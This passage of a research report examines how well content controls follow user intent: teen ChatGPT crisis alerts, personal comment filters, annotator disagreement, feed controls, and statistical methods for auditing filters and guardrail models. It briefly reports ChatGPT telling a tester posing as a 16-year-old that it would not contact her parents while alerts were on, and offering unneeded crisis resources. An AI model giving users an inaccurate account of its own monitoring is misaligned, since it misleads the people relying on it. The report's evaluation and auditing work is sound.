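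The averages combine subjects with very different results. For suicide and self-harm, 88% of replies included some resource both before and after the launch. For depression, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3%, while for substance use it rose from 4% to 58%. ChatGPT also offered crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, although the psychiatrists thought none of those prompts needed them.

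OpenAI replied that its own, larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s during the same period. Both findings could be correct, because the institute counted referrals only on prompts that called for one, whereas OpenAI's description doesn't separate needed referrals from unneeded ones. A system that showed hotlines less often to people who needed them and more often to people who didn't could produce both results.

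### Tests of other companies' products

Most of the comparable tests have examined chatbots' replies, not age prediction or alerts. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but could not safely handle the full range of mental-health conditions. The organization has also rated Gemini's teen protections "high risk" and Meta AI "unacceptable". Its ratings combine judgments of each harm's severity and likelihood, so they can't substitute for error rates.

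The closest comparison for alerts comes from therapy chatbot apps. For Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), researchers working with Stanford psychiatrists held more than 3,100 exchanges with five such apps, covering 13 conditions. According to the institute's ChatGPT report, when it evaluated apps designed for teenagers, an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes.

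Fast alerts are therefore possible, but they are easier for these apps to provide than for ChatGPT. People open the apps to talk about their mental health, while most of what teenagers ask ChatGPT has nothing to do with a crisis, so a larger share of the apps' alarms will be real. A service with fewer users can also check each alarm more carefully.

### What a false alarm costs

Suppose a million teenagers have linked accounts, and 1% of them discuss a real crisis in a given month. A sensitive alert system might catch 90% of these crises and raise a false alarm about 1% of the other teenagers. False alerts would then outnumber correct ones, 9,900 to 9,000, because so few of the teenagers are in crisis. A stricter system might catch 60% of the crises and raise a false alarm about 0.1% of the others. It would send 990 false alerts but miss 4,000 teenagers in crisis instead of 1,000.

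Because a missed crisis can end in death, many parents would choose the sensitive system. But if its false alarms fell at random, about 11% of families would get at least one within a year. Parents who had received one might take the next alert less seriously. A teenager whose parents questioned them about an essay on suicide might unlink the accounts or switch to another chatbot, and a real crisis would then produce no alert.

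Having people check the alarms can reduce this problem, and Fox News reports that trained staff review some cases. But review takes time, and a stranger has to read the teenager's conversation. In August, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how long alerts take, how often the system fails to send them, and how many families have linked accounts. The institute's October report found that OpenAI had still published no safety data for individual features. Without the number of linked accounts, nobody outside the company can estimate how many teenagers in crisis the alerts could cover.

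Alerts also reduce the privacy that OpenAI promises teenagers. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes the parental controls as balanced against teenagers' privacy rights, and parents can't read the chats. The alerts that testers received named the subject of the conversation but not its time. The institute wants OpenAI to add the time and other details so that parents can act on an alert, but more detail would reveal more of what the teenager wrote. Teenagers may not know that alerts exist. On one linked account, ChatGPT assured a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact her parents, even though alerts were on.

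A parent is also not always the right person to alert. The suicidal 14-year-old in the institute's test lived with an abusive father, and one of the testers' messages warned that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The institute counted the missing alert as a failure, but if her father held the linked account, a correct alert could have put her in more danger.

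## How well can people tell a classifier what they want?

Even a filter that follows the user's own written policy can go wrong before the classifier judges any items, because the user may not be able to put a preference into words or may not have settled on one yet.

### Fifteen minutes to build a filter

Wang and colleagues asked 37 non-programmers to build their own comment filters, and measured how closely the filters matched what each person wanted after 15 minutes. The participants, mostly undergraduates at two US universities, imagined that they had posted videos about gun control that had gone viral. Each first labelled 100 comments as "keep" or "remove", and the researchers used these labels as the answer key for that person's filter. The comments came from three videos by The Young Turks, a left-leaning news channel, and about half had a high toxicity score on Perspective. On average,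 participants wanted to remove 35 of the 100.

Each participant then built three filters, each with a different method, in random order and with 15 minutes per filter. For one, they labelled more comments to train a simple classifier, whose least certain predictions determined which comments they labelled next. For another, they wrote rules that removed comments containing certain phrases. For the third, they wrote a prompt describing unwanted comments in ordinary language, and OpenAI's gpt-4-1106-preview, a November 2023 version of GPT-4, applied it.

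The paper shows absolute scores only as curves on a chart, but it gives exact figures for the average differences between the finished filters.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts minus rules | 0.001 | −0.023 | 0.232 | 0.105 |
| Prompts minus labels | −0.003 | 0.074 | 0.205 | 0.141 |
| Rules minus labels | −0.004 | 0.097 | −0.027 | 0.036 |

Prompting had significantly higher recall and F1 than labels or rules, and rules had significantly higher precision than labels. No other differences were statistically significant.

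Prompts caught more of the comments people wanted removed than rules did, but were no more accurate overall. If 35 of 100 comments should be removed, the 0.232 increase in recall means about eight more correct removals. Since accuracy stayed the same, the prompts must also have removed about eight more comments that the participant wanted to keep. These figures are rough because the number of unwanted comments varied by participant. Someone who minds both kinds of error equally would be no better off with prompts. F1 still rises because it doesn't count comments that were correctly kept.

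Prompting was also fast, reaching 95% of its best F1 within about five minutes on average. Participants then made fewer and fewer changes. Rules started lower but kept improving, so prompting's lead in recall shrank from 0.277 at five minutes to 0.232 at fifteen, and a longer session might have narrowed it further. With both methods, precision stalled or fell. Participants tended to add new kinds of unwanted comment, which they found easier than narrowing the descriptions they already had.

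### What participants could not get across

The easiest method depended on how clear a participant's preference was. Participants who could recognise unwanted comments, but couldn't say why they were unwanted, preferred to label examples. Those with a general aim, such as removing hate speech, found prompts easiest. Rules suited people who wanted to avoid one subject. For example, one participant would have used a short list of words to block news of a bombing that affected them personally. When asked to rank the three methods for real use, participants had no clear favourite.

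Prompts often failed to capture differences of degree. One participant couldn't get the model to distinguish threats from comments that merely contained "shoot" or "kill", and another couldn't get it to distinguish mild insults from serious ones. Given a prompt about harmful descriptions, the filter removed the comment "Jessica is the best". Another participant pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt, but the filter still let that comment through.

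Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes like the last two. They follow instructions much better than the GPT-4 of 2023, and Wang and colleagues gave up some accuracy for speed by sending the model ten comments at a time. The model also never saw the videos, so it couldn't determine whether a comment was off topic. A current model could be given that context. But any model would still need each person to supply the line they draw between a mild insult and a serious one. A newer model could present borderline examples, but the person would have to decide them.

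### One filter for people who disagree

For half of the comments in the experiment, at most 75% of the participants who labelled them agreed with the majority view. A filter that always sided with the majority would contradict at least a quarter of the labels on those comments. Even if everyone had agreed about the other half, at least 12.5% of the filter's decisions would have gone against the person it was filtering for. A better classifier couldn't get below that figure if it still made the same decision for everyone.

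Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, found disagreement on a much larger scale. In their study, 17,280 Americans each rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five people rating each comment. Raters disagreed to some extent on 85% of the comments. The researchers had deliberately included many comments likely to divide people, so the figure for ordinary posts would be lower. Still, when Perspective rated a comment 90% likely to be toxic, only half the participants agreed.

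Some of the differences were related to people's circumstances. All else being equal, LGBTQ+ participants had 1.64 times the odds of rating a comment as toxic that other participants had. Hartmann and colleagues found that the word "gay" raises classifiers' scores. An LGBTQ+ user might therefore want a filter that is stricter about insults but more lenient about that word, and a single threshold can't provide both.

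Personal thresholds can still help. Kumar and colleagues estimate that choosing a threshold for each person improved Perspective's accuracy by 86% on average, compared with 22% for thresholds chosen by demographic group. The 86% must be a relative gain, so accuracy can have started no higher than about 54%, perhaps because the sample included many contested comments.

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) calculated how well any single classifier could do. They used ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Classifiers had reached 0.95 on a well-known set of comments in which each comment's single label combined several people's answers.

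Gordon and colleagues instead compared decisions with each person's "primary label", the answer that person would give most often if they judged the same comment many times. They estimated how often people depart from their primary label and removed that noise from the data. Even a hypothetical classifier that predicted every combined label perfectly would score only 0.73 against individuals' primary labels. The correction made little difference in tasks where people mostly agree, such as recognizing objects in photographs.

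A provider that must make one decision for everyone can at least choose whose views to follow. Gordon and his colleagues later developed "jury learning", which lets a moderator pick the mix of people whose judgments a classifier should imitate. In a test described by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, moderators picked groups that were more diverse than the full set of annotators, and this changed 14% of toxicity decisions.

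### People also disagree with themselves

Researchers seldom check whether people would give the same label twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported doing so. In their experiment, 16 people labelled the same texts twice, two weeks apart, and repeated their first answer 74.2% of the time (74.4% for offensive language). Earlier annotators had disagreed about all the texts, which probably made consistency harder.

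Another experiment gave almost the same result without selecting contested texts. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, asked 22 people to label possible hate speech, then to label it again two to eight weeks later. The participants repeated their own answer 74.5% of the time, while any two of them agreed 64.2% of the time. A participant's earlier label therefore predicted their later one only about ten percentage points better than another participant's label did.

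Individuals' match rates ranged from 20% to 91.6%. Random answers to a yes-or-no question would match about half the time, so the person at 20% may have misread the answer options, which the researchers had shuffled.

Other annotators have been much more consistent. The main annotator for *ToxiFrench* (2025), a collection of French comments, relabelled 500 of them and gave the same answer for 97% to 98%, despite marking nearly 10% as "maybe". In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), members of a small research team gave the same answer 86% to 91% of the time on average, depending on the labelling scheme. These people knew their definitions well. Someone setting up a personal filter lacks that practice but may care more about the result than a paid annotator does, so their consistency could fall anywhere in this range.

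Inconsistent labels limit how well even a perfect filter can score. Suppose that a person has a primary label for every item but gives the other answer with probability f, independently each time. Two of their labels match if both are primary or both are slips:

self-agreement = (1 − f)² + f²

A self-agreement rate of 74.5% gives f = 0.15, so a filter that always chose the primary label would match a single round of the person's labels only 85% of the time.

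The ceiling is lower if the slips fall mostly on hard cases. If the person is certain about 49% of the items and tosses a coin on the other 51%, their self-agreement is again 74.5%, but no filter can be expected to match more than 74.5% of their labels. For *ToxiFrench*'s annotator, the first calculation gives a ceiling of nearly 99%. An 85% match could therefore mean a flawless filter for one person and a fairly poor one for another, which matters for any audit that relies on the setter's labels.

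*ToxiFrench* puts the limit for any classifier on its comments at about 90%, the rate at which its two annotators agreed. That limit makes sense for a classifier that has to suit both annotators, but one built only for the first annotator could in principle do better.

### Is there a settled preference to find?

The calculation assumes that people's noisy answers reflect stable opinions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a critique of training AI on human judgments, argues that in many areas they don't. People answer questions even when they have no opinion, forming a judgment on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. The paper extends this argument to content moderation.

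For example, a parent who asks a chatbot to block romantic role-play may never have thought about a child rehearsing *Romeo and Juliet* with it. In that case, a filter that blocks the rehearsal doesn't override any decision the parent made.

In a case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), much of the disagreement between annotators came from lasting individual tendencies, not just from ambiguous items. Some apparent disagreement also comes from mistakes or from questions with more than one acceptable answer. *ToxiREX* (2026), a collection of comments labelled for the reasoning behind toxicity, reports that annotators gave identical answers for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and counted different answers they accepted as equally right as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. These findings are compatible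 with the critique, since a person can have steady leanings and still improvise on a new case.

People also change their minds for good reasons. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeatedly asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Participants changed their answer to the same question 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to settle on a simpler way of deciding, while others varied without a clear pattern. The researchers argue that an AI system should follow a considered change of view and ignore one caused by tiredness, but a list of choices doesn't show which kind of change occurred.

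### Do feed controls change what people see?

Most people press a button such as "Not interested" rather than write a filter, so the recommendation system has to infer what they meant.

Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) studied YouTube's controls using data from 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, was campaigning for stronger controls. In a randomized experiment, the researchers counted a recommendation as bad if it resembled a video the user had already rejected. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" prevented 12% and "Not interested" prevented 11%.

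YouTube replied that its controls apply to a particular video or channel, not a whole topic, according to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*. If so, the buttons may have worked as designed but not done what users meant by clicking them. But someone who clicks "Not interested" can hardly mean only that one video, since they could have skipped it.

The same click can also mean different things. In interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), participants mentioned "Not interested" far more often than blocking or reporting. Some used it to make a repetitive feed more varied, which isn't the same as disliking the subject. Some complained that platforms responded slowly or not at all.

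A more recent test found that the same kind of button on TikTok can work well. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran automated accounts in the mobile app. They trained one account to like cooking videos, then copied its viewing history to new accounts so that any later differences between them came from how each account behaved.

| What the account did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in its feed |
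|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Marked them "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure was not significantly different from the share in a feed with no viewing history. Reaching it took only nine or ten clicks (4.75% of 200 videos). Users would first have to find the button, which TikTok puts in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video.

The researchers then ran 15 longer trials on cooking, fitness and sports betting, and the button clearly worked better than skipping in ten of them. Next, some accounts stopped rejecting the topic and started watching it again. The videos came back in significant numbers in 11 of the 15 trials for accounts that had only skipped them, and in five for accounts that had used the button.

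Kaplan and colleagues call it a relapse when a feed brings back a topic in response to renewed viewing, but the user may have really changed their mind. Responding to the viewing seems reasonable for a topic like cooking. But someone trying to give up gambling may want last month's click on "Not Interested" to count for more than tonight's viewing, and they can't express that with the button.

These results don't contradict Mozilla's, because the studies covered different platforms and measured different things. Mozilla's volunteers were real people with mixed interests, while the TikTok accounts each followed one topic and rejected every video they recognized as being on it. The accounts used GPT-3.5 Turbo to recognize the videos. It missed about a fifth of the cooking videos when checked against human labels, so the true shares were probably somewhat higher. Kaplan and colleagues caution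 that real users may not see the same effects.

A setting that reduces AI-generated content depends on the platform's ability to detect that content. A platform can usually recognize a cooking video from its caption and hashtags, but an AI-generated video may carry no label. Users also differ in what they want the setting to remove. One may want to avoid fake footage of real events, while another objects to any synthetic voice, even over a genuine film. A single switch can't satisfy both users, even with a perfect detector.

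### Should people have their own filters?

The disagreement between people is the best argument for personal filters, because they can reduce errors that no shared filter can avoid. Justice Kennedy's point in *Ashcroft* also applies, since a filter on someone's own feed doesn't restrict anyone else.

The main practical objection is that people may not make the effort. The participants in Wang and colleagues' experiment received $40 and had uninterrupted time for each filter, whereas people usually browse social media in short sessions, for fun. Earlier research cited in the paper found that people often keep default settings even when they see the benefit of changing them. For those people, the filter still blocks whatever fits the provider's definition.

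Building a filter also exposes people to the material they want to avoid. Participants looked at an average of 133 comments when labelling and 127 when writing rules, but only 53 when writing prompts. For someone who wants to block slurs against their own group, even 53 comments may be too many.

A filter that works can have drawbacks too. One participant preferred to let some unpleasant comments through to avoid an echo chamber, and also worried that written instructions would stay fixed while their views changed. Personal filters also take more computation. A shared classifier checks a post once, but if a million followers each have their own prompt, a language model may have to check the same post a million times.

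Wang and colleagues suggest reducing the work by having a language model propose a description after the user has labelled a few examples, or by letting people adjust a filter that a friend or relative made. Borrowing a filter would spare people most of the unpleasant reading, but they would also take on the other person's judgments about borderline cases and might not notice the ones they disagreed with.

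## How should an audit measure whether a control follows its user's intent?

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the people who set the comment filters also recorded what the correct decisions were. Most controls have no such record, so to audit a working control, someone has to judge what it should have done in cases it has already decided. An auditor with access to the provider's logs can sample those cases, but one without access has to rely on narrower tests.

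### Deciding what to estimate

An audit needs a specific question, such as "Of the messages that teenagers sent in October with the sensitive-content switch on, and that their parents would have allowed, what share did the chatbot refuse?" "How accurate is the filter?" is too vague to audit because it doesn't specify the users, the setting, the period, the standard or the denominator. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, call a unit defined this way a slice, and also specify its language and model version. They warn that comparing counts from different slices produces false findings. For example, successful appeals in October may concern blocks from September.

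The auditor also has to choose what to count. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules, so a post with a million views counts a million times as much as a post with one. In a chatbot, the share of users who have at least one message wrongly blocked may matter more than the share of messages wrongly blocked, because a few users can get most of the errors.

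The definition of a block needs the same care. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), a study of bias in language models, counted requests for clarification as refusals because its task called for a one-sentence completion. Many parents interviewed by Driscoll and colleagues wanted the chatbot to ask what the child meant, so they would consider the same response a success.

### Sampling blocked and allowed items

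Suppose a control makes 1,000,000 decisions in a month, of which 20,000 are blocks. A simple random sample of 2,400 decisions would contain only about 48 blocks. The auditor would do better to sample blocked and allowed decisions separately, say 400 blocked and 2,000 allowed, and then weight the results.

The audit has to sample both blocked and allowed items from the logs. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025), a paper on audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, points out that a sample of publicly visible posts leaves out whatever the platform has already deleted. Such a sample can reveal posts that should have been blocked, but not posts that were blocked by mistake.

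For each item, the auditor should archive the text, the preceding conversation, the setting, the score and threshold, the versions of the model and policy, and what the user saw. If a filter withheld a response, the provider has to supply the withheld text. Finnell's library study had no copies of the sites, so nobody could settle whether he had misjudged them or they had changed. For every sampled item, Pinterest stores the identifier, the weight, the label, and the versions of the policy, prompt and model used to label it.

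The setters then label the sampled items without seeing what the control decided. Suppose they would have allowed 60 of the 400 blocked items, or 15%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. Of the 20,000 blocks, about 3,000 were therefore wrong (between 2,300 and 3,700) and 17,000 were right.

Among the 2,000 allowed items, suppose the setters would have blocked four. Each sampled item stands for 490 of the 980,000 allowed items, so the estimate is 1,960 misses, and

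recall = 17,000 ÷ (17,000 + 1,960) ≈ 90%

Without the weights, the auditor would compare 340 correct blocks with four misses and report a recall of 99%.

The 90% is much less certain than the 15%, because it depends on only four items. An exact 95% interval for four cases in 2,000 runs from about 0.05% to 0.51%, which means between 530 and 5,000 misses. Even if the 17,000 is exactly right, recall could therefore be from 77% to 97%, and the control could be letting through between one in 33 and almost one in four of the items it should stop.

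The auditor needs to label more allowed items to narrow this range, because labelling more blocked ones would hardly help. The table assumes that the rate of misses stays the same as the sample grows.

| Allowed items labelled | Misses found | Estimated total misses (95% interval) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4 | 530–5,000 | 77–97% |
| 8,000 | 16 | 1,120–3,180 | 84–94% |
| 20,000 | 40 | 1,400–2,670 | 86–92% |
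| 50,000 | 100 | 1,600–2,380 | 88–91% |

The control's 99.5% accuracy would again hide the problem. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) shows this with a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million news comments. The filter classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones.

Wei and colleagues suggest estimating the miss rate to within 20% of its true value. Toxic comments made up 4.1% of what their filter let through, so a random sample of about 2,250 comments would be enough. The same precision takes a larger sample when a filter misses less, and at the example's rate of 0.2% it takes about 48,000 items.

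### Finding rare misses with fewer labels

Auditors can use stratified sampling to reduce the number of items people must label. They divide the allowed items into bands by a classifier's score, sample more heavily from the high-scoring bands, where misses are likely, and weight each band's result by the band's share of all allowed items. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because people still judge the sampled items and the weights correct for the uneven sampling. In simulations by Wei and colleagues, the best version needed up to half as many labels as random sampling.

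In the worked example, suppose that the 49,000 highest-scoring allowed items contain 80% of the misses. With 2,000 labels, the most efficient split is to label about 620 items from this band and 1,380 from the other 931,000. The auditor would expect to find about 20 misses, instead of four in a random sample of the same size, and the estimate would be about as precise as one from 5,000 random items.

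Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring band. Each miss found there would represent about 675 items, so a single one would raise the estimate by a third. Even if the sample contained no misses, the band could still hold about 2,000. The classifier wrongly gives these items low scores, so extra sampling near the threshold would reveal little about them. A second classifier from another developer might score some of them highly.

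Pinterest's system selects each item with probability proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score. It adds a small constant to the score so that every item has some chance of selection, then corrects the estimate for the unequal probabilities. The resulting sample contains 6 to 11 times as many violations as one weighted by views alone. Too much weight on the risk score can make the estimate less precise. When Dobi and colleagues raised the score to the fourth power in a simulation, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. With such steep weights, a few unlikely selections can dominate the estimate.

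### Whose labels count as correct

The 60 wrong blocks are wrong by the setters' standard. To separate misapplication from mismatch, the auditor needs a second set of labels for the same items, from trained raters who apply the provider's written definition. The 400 blocked items might then divide like this:

| | Setter would block | Setter would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the provider's definition | 330 | 36 |
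| Doesn't fit the definition | 10 | 24 |

Of the 60 wrong blocks, 24 are misapplications and 36 are mismatches. A provider that used only its own definition would count 34 wrong blocks and report 91.5% precision, but precision is 85% when judged by what the setters intended.

The ten items in the lower left are blocks that the setter wanted even though the definition doesn't cover them. A perfect classifier would remove the 24 misapplications but would also let these ten items through. Of the sampled blocks, 366 would remain, and 36 of those (10%) would still be wrong. Fixing them would require changing the definition or offering a finer setting.

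Setters also mislabel some items by accident, which matters most when real misses are rare. If setters mistakenly mark 1% of acceptable items as ones to block, the 2,000 allowed items will produce about 20 false misses alongside the four real ones. The auditor can show setters every apparent error again later, mixed with other items so that they don't know which ones are in doubt. The mix should include some items on which the setter and the control agreed, because rechecking only the errors can only reduce their number. Wang and colleagues told participants to revise earlier labels if their criteria changed, which makes the labels more consistent but hides how much people's judgments change.

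An audit can rarely give a precise result for one person. If a participant in that experiment wanted to remove 35 comments and a filter caught 28 of them, the filter's recall for that person could be anywhere from 64% to 90%.

Intent is harder to measure when the user is a parent, because a parent who labelled a teenager's real messages would read conversations that the product promises to keep private. The auditor could instead ask parents to label new messages written to resemble the real ones, but these might lose the details that made a case difficult. Teenagers could separately label their own messages, which would help to show whether the control is fair to them but wouldn't measure the parent's intent.

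### Uneven errors

An overall error rate can hide a group for which the control works badly. If 40 of the 400 sampled blocks concern LGBT topics and 12 of these are wrong, the group's error rate is 30%, twice the average, but the 95% interval runs from 18% to 45%. Sampling 300 such blocks would reduce the margin to about five points either way. The auditor then weights the group's rate by its real share of all blocks when calculating the overall rate.

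Checking more groups makes a false alarm more likely. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if each test has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent tests have a 40% chance of at least one, and 100 tests have a 92% chance. An auditor should therefore list the groups before looking at the results.

The simple margin of error also assumes that sampled blocks are independent. If the sample contains five blocks from each user and their errors are moderately correlated (0.3), the margin for the 15% estimate grows from 3.5 to 5.2 percentage points. Auditors can take only one block from each user, or recalculate the result many times on random resamples of users, keeping each user's blocks together. Stranisci and colleagues resampled documents in this way when they measured how often filters and guardrails agreed.

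### What appeals can prove

The number of complaints is a poor estimate of the number of errors, as Westerville's library records showed. Agarwal and colleagues argue that successful appeals can still prove a filter is worse than its provider claims. Each successful appeal is a removal the platform reversed, so their total is the minimum number of wrong removals, however few people appeal.

In a hypothetical example, a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong. It removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those decisions, which is already 4.7%. The platform could defend its claim only by showing that more than 36% of the reversals were mistaken or made for other reasons, such as new evidence.

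A low number of successful appeals doesn't show that a control follows its user's intent, because a platform can also lower that number by granting fewer appeals. Counting successful appeals also takes the platform's own rules as the standard, so it can detect when the platform misapplies those rules but not when the rules differ from what the user wants.

### Tests that need no logs

Outsiders can test a control by sending it their own inputs and comparing its decisions. They learn how it responds to particular changes in the input, but not how often it errs in ordinary use, because they chose the inputs.

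One such test uses pairs of prompts that differ only in an identity term. Hartmann and colleagues built about 25,700 pairs from templates and 9,190 from real posts, using 34 pairs of words. The comparison is fair only if the swap leaves everything else unchanged. Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" in a sentence about Ramadan, for instance, changes the group named but also makes the sentence odd. The templates contained no terms for disability and the real posts contained very few, so Hartmann and colleagues could draw no firm conclusion about that group.

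A difference in scores affects users only if it changes a decision, so an audit of a finished product should count the pairs in which the control blocks only one version. Suppose in 1,000 pairs it blocks only the "gay" version 30 times and only the "straight" version five times. Chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in 10,000 tries. This is strong evidence that the word affects decisions on these prompts, but it doesn't show which decision in each pair was right.

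Auditors also have to decide whether to vary the identity of the group a request is about or of the person asking. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) varies the group, while other studies vary the person. In *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026), researchers asked the same mental-health questions with no stated identity, as a straight person and as an LGBTQIA+ person. They saw no refusals, so counting refusals would have missed the problems they found. In nine cases, the answer to the LGBTQIA+ person dwelt on identity more than the question required. In another, the model assumed a sexual identity that nobody had mentioned and discussed that instead of the person's question about voices and medication.

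Another test pairs health questions with explicit requests that use similar words. An auditor might pair "How do I put on a condom?" with a request for an erotic scene in which someone puts one on. The control gets credit only if the question is answered and the scene is blocked, so a control that blocks everything scores zero. A high score shows that the control can tell similarly worded requests apart by their purpose, at least for the kinds of pairs the auditor thought of. The auditor also has to check that the people who set the control want the two requests treated differently.

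Running the same items at every setting shows whether the settings do what their labels suggest. If "medium" and "high" block exactly the same items, switching from one to the other probably has no effect on that kind of content. If "high" lets through items that "medium" blocks, the labels may be reversed, or the decisions may vary by chance. The auditor can check for chance variation by repeating the run.

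*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested two versions of the guardrail model Qwen3Guard, each at a strict and a loose setting. On texts of about 250 words, Qwen3Guard-Gen's strict setting caught 88% of the unsafe items and wrongly flagged 15% of the safe ones. Its loose setting caught 57% and wrongly flagged 4%. The setting therefore works in the expected direction, and a buyer can see how many more safe texts the strict setting wrongly flags. The test can't show whether the items that only the strict setting blocks are the ones a particular person choosing that setting would want blocked.

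To detect unannounced changes, an auditor can run the same items repeatedly, as Dai and colleagues did with saved versions of Wikipedia pages. Because a model may answer the same request differently each time, the auditor needs several runs before any change to learn how much the results normally vary. Detecting small changes takes many items; for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the block rate from 2% to 4%, an auditor needs about 1,140 items at each date if the two samples are independent. Reusing the same items usually lowers that number.

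A clear jump in results between two dates shows that something changed, but not whether the provider altered the classifier, the threshold or the underlying model. Steady results don't rule out a change, since it may affect only subjects that the auditor didn't include.

### Testing the whole product

The classifier's error rate can differ greatly from the error rate that users experience. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 0.3% of acceptable messages and the model behind it wrongly refuses another 2%. A perfect filter would reduce the user's total only from 2.3% to 2%. The model can also compensate for the filter's misses. If the filter catches 90% of harmful requests and the model refuses half of the rest, the product stops 95% of all harmful requests.

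Auditors need to use the actual app, with the account type, age, country and settings of the people they are studying. They should also check that the promised action happens, such as an alert reaching a parent. Dai and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT's web version automatically, so they approximated it by counting a page as blocked if either the moderation classifier or the model rejected it. That is a reasonable guess at how the product works, but only tests in the app can confirm it.

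Tests of the whole product seldom show which part failed. An auditor who finds a wrong refusal needs to run the same text through the classifier alone, if the provider allows it, to learn whether a different threshold would help.

### Long conversations

Guardrail models that work well on short texts can fail badly on long ones. Chen and colleagues hid unsafe passages among harmless text from Wikipedia and tested 13 models, using the stricter setting for models that had two. Average recall fell from 76% at about 250 words to 25% at about 32,000. WildGuard's recall fell from 86% to almost zero, while that of OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard fell only from 84% to 69%.

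To find the cause, the researchers also filled the long texts with copies of the unsafe passage, and recall fell much less, from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore came from harmless text diluting the unsafe passage, not from length itself. Splitting a text into chunks and checking each chunk improved detection.

Text length can also affect how strict a setting is in practice. On the longest texts, Qwen3Guard-Gen's strict setting caught 33% of unsafe items, a smaller share than its loose setting caught on the shortest texts. A parent who chose "strict" could get less protection late in a conversation than "loose" gives at the start.

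Some models also stopped giving valid answers. At the greatest length, about 40% of WildGuard's outputs were unreadable, and the researchers counted these as errors. In a real product, the effect would depend on whether the system blocks or allows a message when its filter fails.

Tests on Wikipedia articles don't capture how people often approach a subject gradually in conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models that respond safely at first may stop doing so under persistent pressure. Computer-generated conversations can also be too easy. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports almost perfect scores for several systems on such conversations. On conversations written by people, Llama Guard 3 scored only 0.695, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, although Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997.

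An auditor should sample whole conversations as well as single messages, and place the same request early in some test conversations and late in others. The auditor should test acceptable requests this way too, because earlier messages could also lead the control to block a harmless question.

### Language models as judges

Labelling 48,000 items by hand is slow and expensive. Pinterest uses a language model to label its representative daily samples, which contain between 10,000 and 100,000 items for each policy area. Dobi and colleagues report that this costs less than a tenth as much as human review.

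Language models are good at recognizing a refusal. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), two model judges agreed closely with a human annotator on 1,540 samples (kappa above 0.89). Deciding whether a refusal was justified is harder. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, found that the measured rate of harmful answers depended heavily on the choice of judge when answers were borderline. It recommends using several different judges.

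When misses are rare, even a small error rate in the judge can badly distort the estimate. Suppose a judge recognizes 90% of the example's misses but also wrongly marks 1% of the acceptable items as misses. The audit would estimate that 1.18% of allowed items should have been blocked, when the true figure is 0.2%. The control's recall would appear to be 60% instead of 90%.

If the auditor knows the judge's recall (r) and false positive rate (f), a formula from medical screening corrects the result:

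true rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

Dobi and colleagues apply it when false positives become large relative to the measured rate. But in the example, an auditor would calculate a recall of 85% if they thought f was 0.9%, and 95% if they thought it was 1.1%. Measuring f to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 human labels, nearly as much work as labelling the sample by hand.

An auditor can reduce the reviewing work by having people check only the items the judge flags. In a sample of 48,000 allowed items containing 96 real misses, the judge would flag about 565 items, and reviewers would find about 86 of the misses among them. Reviewers would also remove the judge's false positives, so these wouldn't distort the estimate. The estimate would still be about 10% too low because the judge overlooks some misses, but the auditor can correct for that after testing the judge on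 known misses.

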